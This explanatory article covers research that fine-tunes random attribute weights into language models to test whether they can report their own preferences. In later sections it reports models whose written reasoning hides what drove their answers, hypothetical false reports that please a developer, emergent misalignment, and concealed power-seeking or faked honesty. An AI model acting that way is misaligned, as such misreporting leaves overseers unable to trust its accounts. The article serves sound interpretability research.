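# Random attribute weights as ground truth for preferences trained into language models

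## What is a multi-attribute choice task, and why train made-up preferences into a model?

In a multi-attribute choice task, someone picks between options that differ in several measurable ways, and must give up one advantage to get another. Psychologists use these tasks to study how people decide. Since 2025, researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test whether a model can correctly describe how it makes decisions. They draw a set of preferences at random, train the model to choose in line with them, and then ask the model what its preferences are. Because the researchers know which preferences they drew, they can check the model's answers. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) extended it by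 examining what changes inside the model.

### Two condos and a weighted sum

Suppose a buyer has to choose between two condos. The first has 1,300 square feet, nine-foot ceilings and 60 decibels of street noise. The second has 900 square feet, eleven-foot ceilings and 40 decibels of street noise. Floor area, ceiling height and noise are the attributes of this choice. An attribute weight is a number that represents how much an attribute matters to the buyer. It is positive if the buyer wants more of the attribute and negative if the buyer wants less.

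The usual way to turn weights into a choice is to put every attribute on a common scale from 0 to 1, multiply each by its weight, and add up the results:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \cdot \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the ends of that attribute's range, $w_i$ is the attribute's weight, and $k$ is the number of attributes. The buyer takes the option with the higher total $U$. Suppose condos on this market range from 500 to 1,500 square feet in area, from 8 to 12 feet in ceiling height and from 30 to 70 decibels in noise, and the buyer's weights are +50 for area, +20 for ceiling height and −80 for noise. The first condo then scores 40 + 5 − 60 = −15 and the second 20 + 15 − 20 = 15, so the buyer takes the second. A more unusual buyer, with weights of +100, −60 and +10, wants space and low ceilings and mildly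 likes noise. This buyer takes the first condo, which scores 72.5 against −2.5 for the second.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter to the choice. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every total by ten, so the same condo still has the highest total. A weight also means little without the range it applies to. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* defines weights as relative valuations of a shift from the bottom of a scale to the top, so a weight on ceiling height would mean something quite different if every condo had ceilings between 8 feet and 8 feet 6 inches. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) listed several shortcomings of a consulting firm's first attempt to quantify its goals, including that the planners had set weights without explicitly considering the ranges.

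The weighted sum is part of a larger theory that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made usable for practical decisions in 1976. Their general approach lets attributes interact. Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010) call the weighted sum the simplest and most important function of its kind, but it doesn't allow interactions and works only under certain independence conditions. A buyer who cares about high ceilings in a large condo but not in a small one violates these conditions, because no single weight on ceiling height fits both cases.

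In the preface to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Keeney and Raiffa call decision analysis prescriptive, an aid for people who want to think hard about a problem rather than an account of what people actually do. They add that most people do not attempt to think systematically about hard choices under uncertainty. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) fitted several decision models to people's choices between homes and between movies, and the weighted sum was the best description for only 40% of participants. This makes it hard to infer preferences from the choices of a person or an ordinary language model. The difficulty is much smaller when researchers generate the choices themselves from a weighted sum.

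### What training leaves behind

The text a language model generates depends on a very large set of internal numbers, its parameters. Engineers often call these weights too, but they are unrelated to attribute weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired response, and adjusts the parameters to make those responses more probable. If every prompt describes two condos and every response is the letter A or B, the examples show choices without stating the rule behind them. A model that then picks the right letter for condos that were not in the examples must have learned something that works like the rule.

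The context window is the text a model can draw on while it responds: its instructions, the user's question and whatever it has written so far. In these experiments, nothing passes from one context window to the next except what training has already put into the parameters. Plunkett and colleagues use separate windows for making choices and reporting weights, so a model cannot look back over its choices, notice that it keeps picking the quiet condo, and conclude that it dislikes noise.

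### Why a plausible reason is hard to mark

When asked why it preferred the second condo, an ordinary model may well answer that quiet mattered most. That sounds right because most people like quiet, but a model with no access to its own workings could give the same answer from general knowledge about home buyers. Checking the answer against the model's choices does not settle whether it has such access, because the same general knowledge may be steering the choices. The stated reasons and the choices would then agree without either depending on the other.

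There are signs that this happens. Atkinson and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family of openly available models before training any preferences into them. In all but the smallest model, the weights the model reported agreed with the weights implied by its choices more closely than expected by chance. The researchers suspect that both sets of weights reflect common sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a related shortcut in experiments where models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text matched the models' predictions, so success at the task did not prove that a model had consulted its internal states.

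One response is to estimate the model's priorities statistically from its choices and compare them with its stated reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products that differed on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, each at a low, medium or high level. They fitted a regression to each model's choices and used it to infer which attribute had most influenced each new choice. Across four model families, with and without extended reasoning, the regression correctly predicted about 80% of the models' choices on new problems. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one inferred from the regression about 61% of the time.

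The other 39% is hard to interpret. The models may have misdescribed themselves, or the regression, which got roughly one choice in five wrong, may have identified the wrong driver. Freedman and Toni treat the regression as an operational reconstruction of the model's priorities and "not as direct access to ground truth".

Another response is to ask only questions that an experiment can settle. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a given edit to a prompt would change their answer, then compared the predictions with what the models did. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading insertion would make no difference, but it moved GPT-5.5 from the correct answer of 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Such predictions can be scored beyond dispute, but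 they only concern what the model will do. This method doesn't measure how heavily each consideration counted, which is what a person usually wants to know when they ask "why?"

### Putting the preference in first

Plunkett and colleagues made up preferences and trained them into models, rather than trying to discover preferences the models already had. For each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, they drew five attribute weights at random and used the weighted sum to work out which option the character would choose. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these choices, a step called preference training. The weights do not appear in the training text. Because they are random, Macbeth is as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings, so general knowledge about home buyers doesn't help predict what he wants.

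This approach draws on two earlier studies. In one of them, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without giving the response. Each model predicted its own outputs better than other models could, which suggested that it had information about itself that the others lacked. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) question this inference in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, because two models with different training data may differ in ways that produce such an advantage without introspection. Even if the inference is right, the result concerns outputs and not the reasons behind them. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, a model might succeed by simulating itself. To predict whether its answer to a riddle would begin with a vowel, it could work out the answer internally and check the first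 letter, without knowing why it arrived at that answer.

Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), came closer to studying reasons. They fine-tuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking or avoiding risks, and then asked the models to describe themselves, with no hint of the tendency in the context window. The models could often describe it. For instance, models trained to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure, though the training examples contained no such statement. Plunkett and colleagues observe that this leaves two explanations. Either the models had some access to the tendency, or the training that instilled it also instilled a habit of describing themselves that way. Random weights do not by themselves decide between these explanations, and Plunkett and colleagues leave the question open for their own results too.

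Betley and colleagues did not measure how much detail a model can report about its preferences. For a tendency such as risk-seeking, the model only has to say whether it leans towards risk or away from it, and a blind guess is right half the time. With five signed weights, a model that guessed would get all the signs right only once in 32 attempts, and it would still have to report the sizes. With 100 characters there are 500 numbers to report, and a report can be partly right. It may correctly put noise above floor area, for example, but exaggerate the gap. This test therefore measures the degree of accuracy, while the earlier one gave something close to a yes-or-no result.

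Both studies express that degree as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that reaches 1 when two sets of values rise and fall exactly in step. Correlation ignores overall scale, which suits weights because choices reveal only their relative sizes. A drawback is that adding 40 to every reported weight would also leave the correlation unchanged, even though a buyer with those weights would make different choices.

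### Target, learned and reported weights

A model's report of its preferences should be checked against its learned weights, which researchers estimate from a fresh batch of its choices. The target weights, which the researchers drew at random, are not quite the right standard, because fine-tuning does not copy them perfectly into the model. Suppose Macbeth's target weight for floor area is −70, a strong preference for a small condo. After preference training, the model may keep some of the ordinary liking for space and choose as if the weight were −40. The accurate report is then −40, even though the training fell short of the target. A report of −70 would match the target but misdescribe the model's behaviour.

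The correlation between the learned weights and the target weights, which Atkinson and colleagues call decision performance, shows whether preference training worked. The correlation between the reported weights and the learned weights, which they call faithfulness, shows whether the model describes what it does. If we compared the reported weights directly with the target weights, we couldn't tell whether a low score came from poor learning or poor reporting.

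Faithfulness is calculated without the target weights, but they are still essential. Training toward them moves the learned weights away from anything common sense would suggest. They also give researchers a check that Freedman and Toni lacked. If an estimate made from the model's choices closely matches the rule the researchers trained in, they have good reason to trust the estimate.

The two correlations also don't have to move together. Partway through training one 32-billion-parameter model, Atkinson and colleagues measured a decision performance of 0.82 but a faithfulness of only about 0.25. By then the model was choosing largely as its characters would, but its description of how it chose had little to do with its actual choices.

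## How are the scenarios, weights and training examples built?

A short program can generate all the training data, because a character's target weights and the numbers that describe the two options determine every choice. Before running it, researchers have to decide what the characters shop for, how to draw the weights and how to word the prompts.

### Characters, domains and attributes

Each of the 100 scenarios in the 2025 study pairs one character with one domain. Macbeth chooses only between condos, and the fictional spy Jason Bourne only between central vacuum systems. The characters help keep the scenarios distinct, and they avoid conflict with any training that taught a model to deny having preferences of its own.

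Every domain has five attributes, each a quantity with a unit. Bourne's vacuum systems differ in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration efficiency. Plunkett and colleagues generated the characters, domains and attributes with two language models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then lightly edited them by hand. Their public code repository contains all 100 scenarios and 100 more without target weights. The additional scenarios are for measuring a model's native weights, which are the weights it uses in a domain where nobody has trained preferences into it.

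Each attribute also needs a lowest and a highest value. The program picks the options' values from within this range, and later divides by the range's width when it computes the weighted sum.

### Drawing the weights and the options

For each character, the program draws five weights independently from a uniform distribution between −100 and 100, so each weight has an even chance of being negative. One weight in ten falls between −10 and 10, so about two characters in five have at least one attribute that hardly matters to them. A model's description of such a character is accurate only if it includes this near-indifference as well as any strong likes and dislikes.

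The five weights are drawn independently, so a character may strongly prefer both high ratings and small rooms. A real traveller who insists on a highly rated hotel probably wants a reasonably large room too.

The program then generates pairs of options. Atkinson and colleagues sample each attribute value uniformly from its range and round it to a precision that depends on the range's width, so a room measures 458 square feet rather than 458.27. Because the values are independent, a new, quiet, central hotel is as likely to have a terrible rating as a good one. Real hotels don't vary like this, but the independence is useful here because no attribute can serve as a proxy for another.

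### Labelling one pair of hotels

To label a pair, the program only needs the difference between the two options' weighted sums, in which the lowest value of each range cancels out:

$$U(A)-U(B)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values on attribute $i$. The label is A if the result is positive and B if it is negative.

The two hotels below come from an example prompt by Atkinson and colleagues, in which Prometheus is choosing where to stay. The ranges and weights are illustrative.

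| Attribute | Hotel A | Hotel B | Width of range | (A − B) ÷ width | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre (miles) | 2.8 | 4.9 | 10 | −0.21 | +60 | −12.60 |
| Room size (square feet) | 458 | 428 | 500 | +0.06 | −32 | −1.92 |
| Guest rating (stars) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 4 | +0.225 | −80 | −18.00 |
| Noise (decibels) | 37 | 46 | 50 | −0.18 | +44 | −7.92 |
| Age (years) | 0 | 2 | 50 | −0.04 | +12 | −0.48 |
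| Total | | | | | | −40.92 |

The total is about −40.9, so the label is B. This Prometheus picks the hotel that is farther out, noisier and worse rated, with a smaller room in an older building, which a traveller with ordinary tastes would have no reason to choose. A gap this size is unremarkable for these weights, because the difference between two random hotels has a standard deviation of about 47 if their values are uniform across the ranges.

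All five contributions favour the same hotel here, which happens in only one random pair in sixteen. The signs of the weights alone determine the label of such a pair. In most pairs, some contributions favour each hotel, so the label also carries some information about the sizes of the weights. If Hotel B had 4.9 stars instead of 3.1, it would win by only 4.9 points, because Prometheus dislikes high ratings. If B were also a mile closer to the centre, it would lose another 6 points and A would win by 1.1. The label changes when the extra stars outweigh the extra miles. A model trained on many pairs near such points can learn how much a mile matters relative to a star.

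Each label gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy. Fifty labels narrow down the ratios between the five weights a good deal, but no number of labels can determine the weights' overall scale.

Plunkett and colleagues generated 50 labelled pairs for each character, or 5,000 in all. This gives ten pairs for each weight the model has to learn. The labels contain no noise because the option with the higher total is always labelled as preferred, even if the margin is a fraction of a point.

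### The two prompts

The program writes each pair out as a prompt. The prompt starts with a general instruction to make hypothetical decisions for various people or characters, followed by a tag marking the decision task and an instruction to reply with only A or B. The model must then imagine that it is, say, Prometheus and pick the hotel it would prefer. The prompt lists the five values for each hotel. In a training example, the desired response is only the correct letter.

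The model responds with a single letter, so it can't work through the sum in writing. Whatever it does in place of the five multiplications must happen internally, before it answers. Atkinson and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which can write out their reasoning before answering, but switched this off for training and nearly all tests by prefilling an empty reasoning section.

The report prompt has the same general instruction and character, and again gives two options with their values, but the task is different. The researchers ask the model how heavily it believes it weighted each of the five attributes while making its decision, on a scale from −100 to 100. They ask for the reply in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values, and tell the model not to state the decision itself. For the hotels, if the model had learned the target weights exactly, a perfectly accurate reply would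 pair distance with 60, room size with −32 and so on.

The prompt's wording is slightly odd, because the model has made no decision in that context window. It may choose a hotel internally and describe how it chose, or it may produce something it has stored about Prometheus and hotels.

To enforce the JSON format, Atkinson and colleagues begin the model's reply with an opening brace and a quotation mark, stop it at the closing brace, and discard any reply that is not valid JSON or doesn't name exactly the five expected attributes. In both studies, preference training includes only decision prompts, so a model that reports its weights well after this stage has not been trained on any examples of reports.

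Neither prompt gives the attributes' ranges, which makes reporting the weights harder than choosing between options. To choose like the Prometheus in the table, a model only needs a rate for each attribute (6 points per mile, −20 per star and 0.88 per decibel). To report +60 for distance, it also needs an estimate of the range, about ten miles for these hotels, which it could learn from the spread of values in the training examples. A model with the right rates but the wrong ranges would choose correctly and still misreport its weights.

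### Fine-tuning GPT-4o

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models through OpenAI's service and kept its default settings. Training went through the 5,000 examples three times and updated the models' parameters after every batch of ten examples, for a total of 1,500 updates. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was 2 times OpenAI's base rate for GPT-4o and 1.8 times for GPT-4o-mini.

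Introspection training, the later round of fine-tuning, paired the report prompt with the correct weights as the desired response. The number of passes and the learning rates stayed the same, but the batch size dropped to one.

Anyone with access to the service could repeat these steps. But OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's parameters, so outside researchers cannot examine what the training changed, only what the trained model writes.

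### Rescaled weights and low-rank adapters

To study this, Atkinson and colleagues moved the experiment to the openly available Qwen3 models. They kept the 100 characters, five attributes and weighted sum, and adapted the prompts to Qwen3's format.

They also added a step to the drawing of the weights. After drawing five numbers between −100 and 100, they divide all five by the size of the largest, multiply by 100 and round to whole numbers:

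$$p_i = \text{round}\left(\frac{100\, w_i}{\max_j |w_j|}\right)$$

In the hotel example, the largest weight is −80, so every weight is multiplied by 1.25, and +60, −32, −80, +44 and +12 become +75, −40, −100, +55 and +15. The gap between the hotels grows from −40.9 to about −51.2, and Prometheus still chooses B. Rescaling doesn't change any labels, except that rounding could change the label of a nearly tied pair. It is meant to give each character at least one full-strength preference, and it also puts the target weights on the same scale as the learned weights that the researchers estimate later.

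Rescaling usually stretches the weights only modestly, because the largest of five such draws averages about 83 in size. Without it, about three characters in a hundred would have no weight larger than 50 in either direction. Their choices would look as decisive as any other character's, so a model could not learn from those choices that the weights are small.

Rather than adjust all of Qwen3's parameters, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters that sit alongside the original ones. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced the technique in *LoRA* (2021), because retraining every parameter becomes less feasible as models grow. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. An adapter leaves such a matrix frozen and adds a correction to its output. In the notation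 of *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a Bayesian version of the technique, the output for an input $x$ is

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

where $\theta_0$ is the frozen matrix and training changes only $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The matrix $\theta_A$ reduces the input to a handful of numbers, and $\theta_B$ expands these into a correction of full length. The size of the handful is the adapter's rank, $r$. With a rank of 8, everything the adapter contributes at that point in the model has to pass through eight numbers.

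This greatly reduces the number of parameters to train. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 80,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. On the four models they tested, the results matched or beat those of full fine-tuning.

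Adapters usually start with small random numbers in $\theta_A$ and zeros in $\theta_B$. This makes the correction zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original at the first step of training. The original matrices stay frozen, so anything the model learns about Prometheus's taste in hotels has to be in the adapters. Researchers can also switch adapters off in some layers and see which abilities disappear, which is not possible with GPT-4o.

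Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They added a rank-8 adapter to each of the seven large matrices in every layer. Four of these matrices are in the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, and three are in the part that processes each position separately. The largest model has 64 layers and therefore 448 adapters.

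The main settings of the two studies compare as follows.

| | Plunkett and colleagues | Atkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3, five sizes |
| Target weights | Uniform draws from −100 to 100 | The same draws, rescaled so that the largest is 100 or −100 |
| Passes through the examples | 3 | 1 |
| Examples per update | 10 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 2 or 1.8 times OpenAI's base rate | 0.0001, reached after 1,600 warm-up steps |

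The Qwen3 runs use AdamW, a standard algorithm for updating parameters, with its two momentum settings at 0.9 and 0.99, a gradient limit of 1.0, no weight decay and a random seed of 2025. Atkinson and colleagues say their adapters use rank-stabilised scaling, which normally multiplies the correction by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, but a formula elsewhere in their appendix uses $\alpha/r$. They set both $\alpha$ and $r$ to 8, so the multiplier is either about 2.8 or 1, and a full reproduction would require checking the code to see which.

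The Qwen3 models were also trained on far more choices than GPT-4o. If checkpoint numbers count training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model had been trained on 32,000 choices by checkpoint 1000, or about 320 per character, and 96,000 by checkpoint 3000. It was trained on each choice only once, while GPT-4o was trained on 50 choices per character, three times each. Because the studies differ in model, training method and amount of data, a gap between their results can't be attributed to any one of these.

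For their main experiments, Atkinson and colleagues also tuned the training settings of the 32-billion-parameter model. They tried 15 random combinations, out of 108 possible, of learning rate, weight decay, warm-up, rank and learning-rate schedule, and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. It differed from the starting settings mainly in having a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve and a weight decay of 0.01, which pulls the trained parameters slightly towards zero.

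No training example contained a report, but the researchers chose the settings partly because the resulting model reported accurately. The model's faithfulness is therefore evidence that preference training can produce accurate reports under favourable settings, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens.

The researchers built one more kind of model to compare the internals of accurate and inaccurate reporters. They froze a model that had already learned the 100 characters and trained a new adapter on top of it for a single new character. Each of these adapters has a rank of only 2 and a learning rate ten times higher, and is trained for 24 steps of 32 choices each, a total of 768 choices by one character. The frozen model can already read the prompt and compare two options, so the researchers expected the small adapter to store little besides the new character's preferences.

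## Which decisions are chosen, and how do they avoid the model's existing values?

With random weights, about half of all characters will want less of whatever an attribute measures. This is harmless when the attribute is floor area. If the characters were choosing medicines and the attribute were safety, each would have an even chance of preferring the more dangerous drug. Training the model to pick that drug would work against values its developer had deliberately trained into it.

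### What a usable domain needs

Every attribute needs a number. Those measured in square feet, decibels, miles or stars in a guest rating already have one, but somebody would have to invent a scale for a condo's charm. The weighted sum also assumes that a character wants either as much of an attribute as possible or as little as possible. A refrigerator's capacity would therefore work well, but its internal temperature would not, because nearly everyone wants a value in the middle.

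The five attributes must also be able to vary independently between options. A condo domain could not include total price, floor area and price per square foot together, because any two of them determine the third.

Finally, a preference in either direction has to be morally acceptable. Wanting a small condo with low ceilings is odd but harmless, while wanting an unsafe medicine is harmful. Freedman and Toni could ask models to compare drugs on efficacy and safety because they were measuring priorities the models already had. Drug comparisons would be a problem for researchers who wanted to replace those priorities with random ones, since the random ones could favor unsafe drugs.

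The domains that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated include loans, vacations and refrigerators, the last with Thor as the shopper. GPT-4o thus helped write a test that it later took. It had no part in drawing the weights, so helping could not have revealed the answers. But the test may have been a little easier for it, because a language model already associates these attributes with each product.

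Plunkett and colleagues say they focused on attribute weights because these are easy to measure from behaviour. They do not say that they chose consumer goods to avoid moral conflict. That is an inference from the domains, and a simpler explanation is that research on human choice often uses such goods, as Morris and colleagues did with homes and movies.

### Why the model chooses for Macbeth

The researchers say they used characters to make the scenarios more distinct, since one model has to learn a hundred sets of weights and some of the products are similar. A name in the prompt is an extra cue to which set applies, though the product alone would be enough because no two characters shop for the same thing.

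They also wanted to avoid a conflict with post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some developers have used this stage to discourage models from expressing preferences. For example, an early version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* included a principle favouring the response "least likely to imply that you have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". Anthropic had its model, Claude, criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of such principles, then trained it further by rewarding the answers that an AI judge preferred under them. If researchers asked such a model how heavily it weighted street noise, it might reply that it has no preferences about condos. It can answer a question about Macbeth's preferences without claiming any of its own.

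Models vary in how often they deny having preferences. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, asked 115 models which creative writing prompt they would choose purely for their own enjoyment. The first reply denied having preferences in 11.4% of 4,595 conversations. The rate was 25% or lower for 101 of the models, but between 82% and 95% for the Qwen 3.5 family. Denials also depended on the question. They appeared in 5% of GPT-5.1's first replies, but in 85% of its replies to a later survey about the quality of its thinking.

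These figures describe what models write, and they can't show how much of it comes from training or whether the denials are false. DeTure nevertheless argues that if a model has learned to misrepresent its own states, we can't trust its reports about anything else. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) defends the narrower claim that a model's statements about its experience are poor evidence about that experience when we know that training produced them. The case for using characters does not depend on this dispute. It requires only that some models have a stock reply to questions about their preferences, and that a question about Macbeth is less likely to trigger it.

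Developers' policies also change. In a later version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants to avoid Claude "masking or suppressing internal states it might have".

The characters turned out not to be essential. The 2025 study's researchers have since run similar experiments in which the model makes its own choices, and they report similar results but give no figures. Trained denial was apparently not a serious obstacle in those experiments, but it could still be one for a model that denies having preferences nine times out of ten.

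When a model chooses for Macbeth, it is also unclear whose preferences the experiment measures. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that a model's default assistant and the characters it plays share some internal mechanisms. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, and fitted a linear formula that predicted its preferences from its internal activity. Then they asked it to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's preferences, while a formula that captured only the assistant's preferences should have done no better than −0.15.

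The researchers could also control the choices directly by strengthening the pattern the formula had identified while the model read one task and weakening it while the model read the other. Depending on which task they favoured, the model's chance of choosing a given task ranged from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six characters.

These characters were created by prompting, not fine-tuning, and the overlap was only partial. Still, the result gives some reason to think that an experiment on Macbeth's choices is informative about how the model itself chooses. It also means that using a character may not fully keep the model's own values out of the choices.

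### What a clash would do to the measurement

Suppose researchers did use medicines, and Macbeth's target weight for safety was −80. The model might refuse to choose the dangerous drug or to report how it weighted safety. Researchers discard reports that don't follow the required format, so these refusals would be missing from the results. Most of them would come from the domains where honest reporting was hardest, so the remaining reports would overstate how well the model reports its weights. A model could also follow the format but avoid answering by giving every attribute a weight of zero.

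Alternatively, the model might learn only part of the preference and end up with a weight of −20. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that common-sense biases had a mild effect of this kind even for consumer goods. A report of −20 would still be accurate, but incomplete learning moves the weights closer to what a model could guess from background knowledge, so the researchers need a separate control for that.

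It would be worse if the model fully learned the −80 weight but reported +60 because its developer would approve of that answer. Faithfulness would fall, but researchers couldn't tell whether the model lacked access to its weight or had access and gave the approved answer anyway. If the character really did value safety, the same habit would produce an accurate report by luck.

Harmful preferences could also affect the model outside the domain. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that even harmless preferences can cause it. Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on replies that expressed unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on a standard set of test questions.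 Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect.

Random weights also produce many unpopular tastes, so an odd preference about condos may not be entirely neutral. But the two kinds of training differ in ways that may matter. Woodruff's models stated the unpopular opinions as their own, whereas in preference training the model answers A or B for somebody else, and about half of the weights point in the usual direction.

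### Do ordinary subjects escape a model's values?

The case for neutral domains has so far assumed that a model's values can affect answers they should have nothing to do with. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage*. In one experiment, they asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Half of the prompts swapped the causes.

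The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates when the prompt mentioned no bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side about half the time. If $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both versions of the bet, then

$$\text{bias} = 2(p-0.5)$$

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the leading models, at 0.16, with 58% of its estimates favouring the good cause.

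The models' written reasoning did not always disclose the bias. Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for the good side of the threshold. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet, but revised their estimates until the estimates fell on the good side. As in the false report about medicine, the explanation gave a different consideration from the one the answer depended on.

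Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is closer to shopping than to the openly moral subject of a bet about good and bad causes. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a separate context window, a group of friends who couldn't agree on their weekend plans asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. The researchers ran 10,000 such pairings and calculated the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it. The correlation would be close to zero for a model that really picked at random.

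For GPT-5.5, the correlation was 0.82. It fell only to 0.53 when the model could look up the current time to six decimal places, which is enough to make a random choice. The model often looked at the time before deciding how to interpret the digits. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting, but Opus 4.7 did at a lower one. Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. Given two different clock readings, it used two different rules, both of which selected the mountain.

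The activities were not all morally neutral. The list included a hunting trip, and the activities with low ratings tended to be polarising, risky or expensive. The models may also have been steering the friends towards what was good for them, an explanation that Betley and colleagues consider less likely but cannot rule out. But choosing between a mountain and a nightclub is an ordinary decision, and the models' preferences still affected it. We can't tell whether the effect is weaker for ordinary subjects than for moral ones, because one experiment measured a share of estimates and the other a correlation.

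Models therefore already have preferences about consumer goods. The advantage of using these goods is that training can largely override those preferences, as the Qwen3 results suggest, and a model has little reason to conceal the new ones.

The prompts also leave out brand names, which removes another source of bias. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to choose the best of four answers to each question in a set about mathematical proofs. The same model had written all four answers, but the researchers randomly labelled them with the names of different models. Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%.

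### Refrigerators and hidden motives

Neutral domains leave out the cases where an accurate report would be most valuable. Plunkett and colleagues hope that introspection training will help models report dangerous influences on their choices, such as a motive to seek power. A model might have a strong reason to hide a wish for power but has no reason to hide what it looks for in a refrigerator, so a high score on refrigerators doesn't show whether it would report that wish. They concede that their training won't help with a model that is already deceptive and aware enough of its situation to fake honesty during training.

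Self-knowledge may fail to generalize even when a model has no reason to hide anything. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that teaching models about themselves had narrow effects and did not consistently improve their reports about their capabilities or their tendency to flatter users. Models that had received one form of this training were hardly better at describing their general dispositions, with average scores rising from 0.18 to 0.19 for a Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for a Qwen model.

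Some researchers accept the conflict with a model's values to study behaviour much closer to what a safety researcher would want to detect. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tune models to behave in specific ways, such as downplaying medical problems, and use them as labelled examples to train other models to describe what they have learned. However, if a model doesn't report that it downplays medical problems, it may be unable to report this or merely disinclined to.

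That ambiguity is a good reason to start with preferences about refrigerators. If a model can't report a preference when nothing discourages it from doing so, we can learn very little from its failure to report a more dangerous motive.

The 2025 study acknowledges that its setup is somewhat artificial and that purchases are not the most important decisions a model makes. The researchers say they are extending the method to more realistic and safety-relevant domains. Atkinson and colleagues, who used the same kind of shopping decisions, leave open whether their findings apply to complex reports that nobody can check.

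## How do researchers check which weights the model learned?

Both studies score a model's reports against its learned weights, because preference training only approximates the target weights. Researchers estimate the learned weights by giving the trained model new pairs of options and finding the weights that best explain its choices.

Plunkett and colleagues departed from this standard once. During introspection training, their example reports contained the target weights, although the learned weights would have been more accurate. They did not want a model to improve merely by learning to report the gaps between the target and learned weights. After training, they again compared the model's reports with the learned weights.

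### From choices to coefficients

Both studies use logistic regression, a standard method for explaining choices between two options. It assumes that the model adds up weighted differences, as the rule behind the training labels does, and that a larger total in favour of A makes the answer A more probable:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \beta_i d_i}},\qquad d_i=\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the same scaled difference as in the labelling formula, and $\beta_i$ is a coefficient to be estimated. If the total is zero, the options tie and each has a probability of one half. Rearranging the formula gives

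$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i d_i$$

so a coefficient is the rise in the log-odds of choosing A when option A moves from the bottom of an attribute's range to the top. Apart from the unit, this is what an attribute weight means, and the fitted coefficients are the learned weights.

To fit them, a computer looks for the coefficients that make the following quantity as large as possible:

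$$\sum_t\Big[y_t\log P_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-P_t)\Big]-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i^2$$

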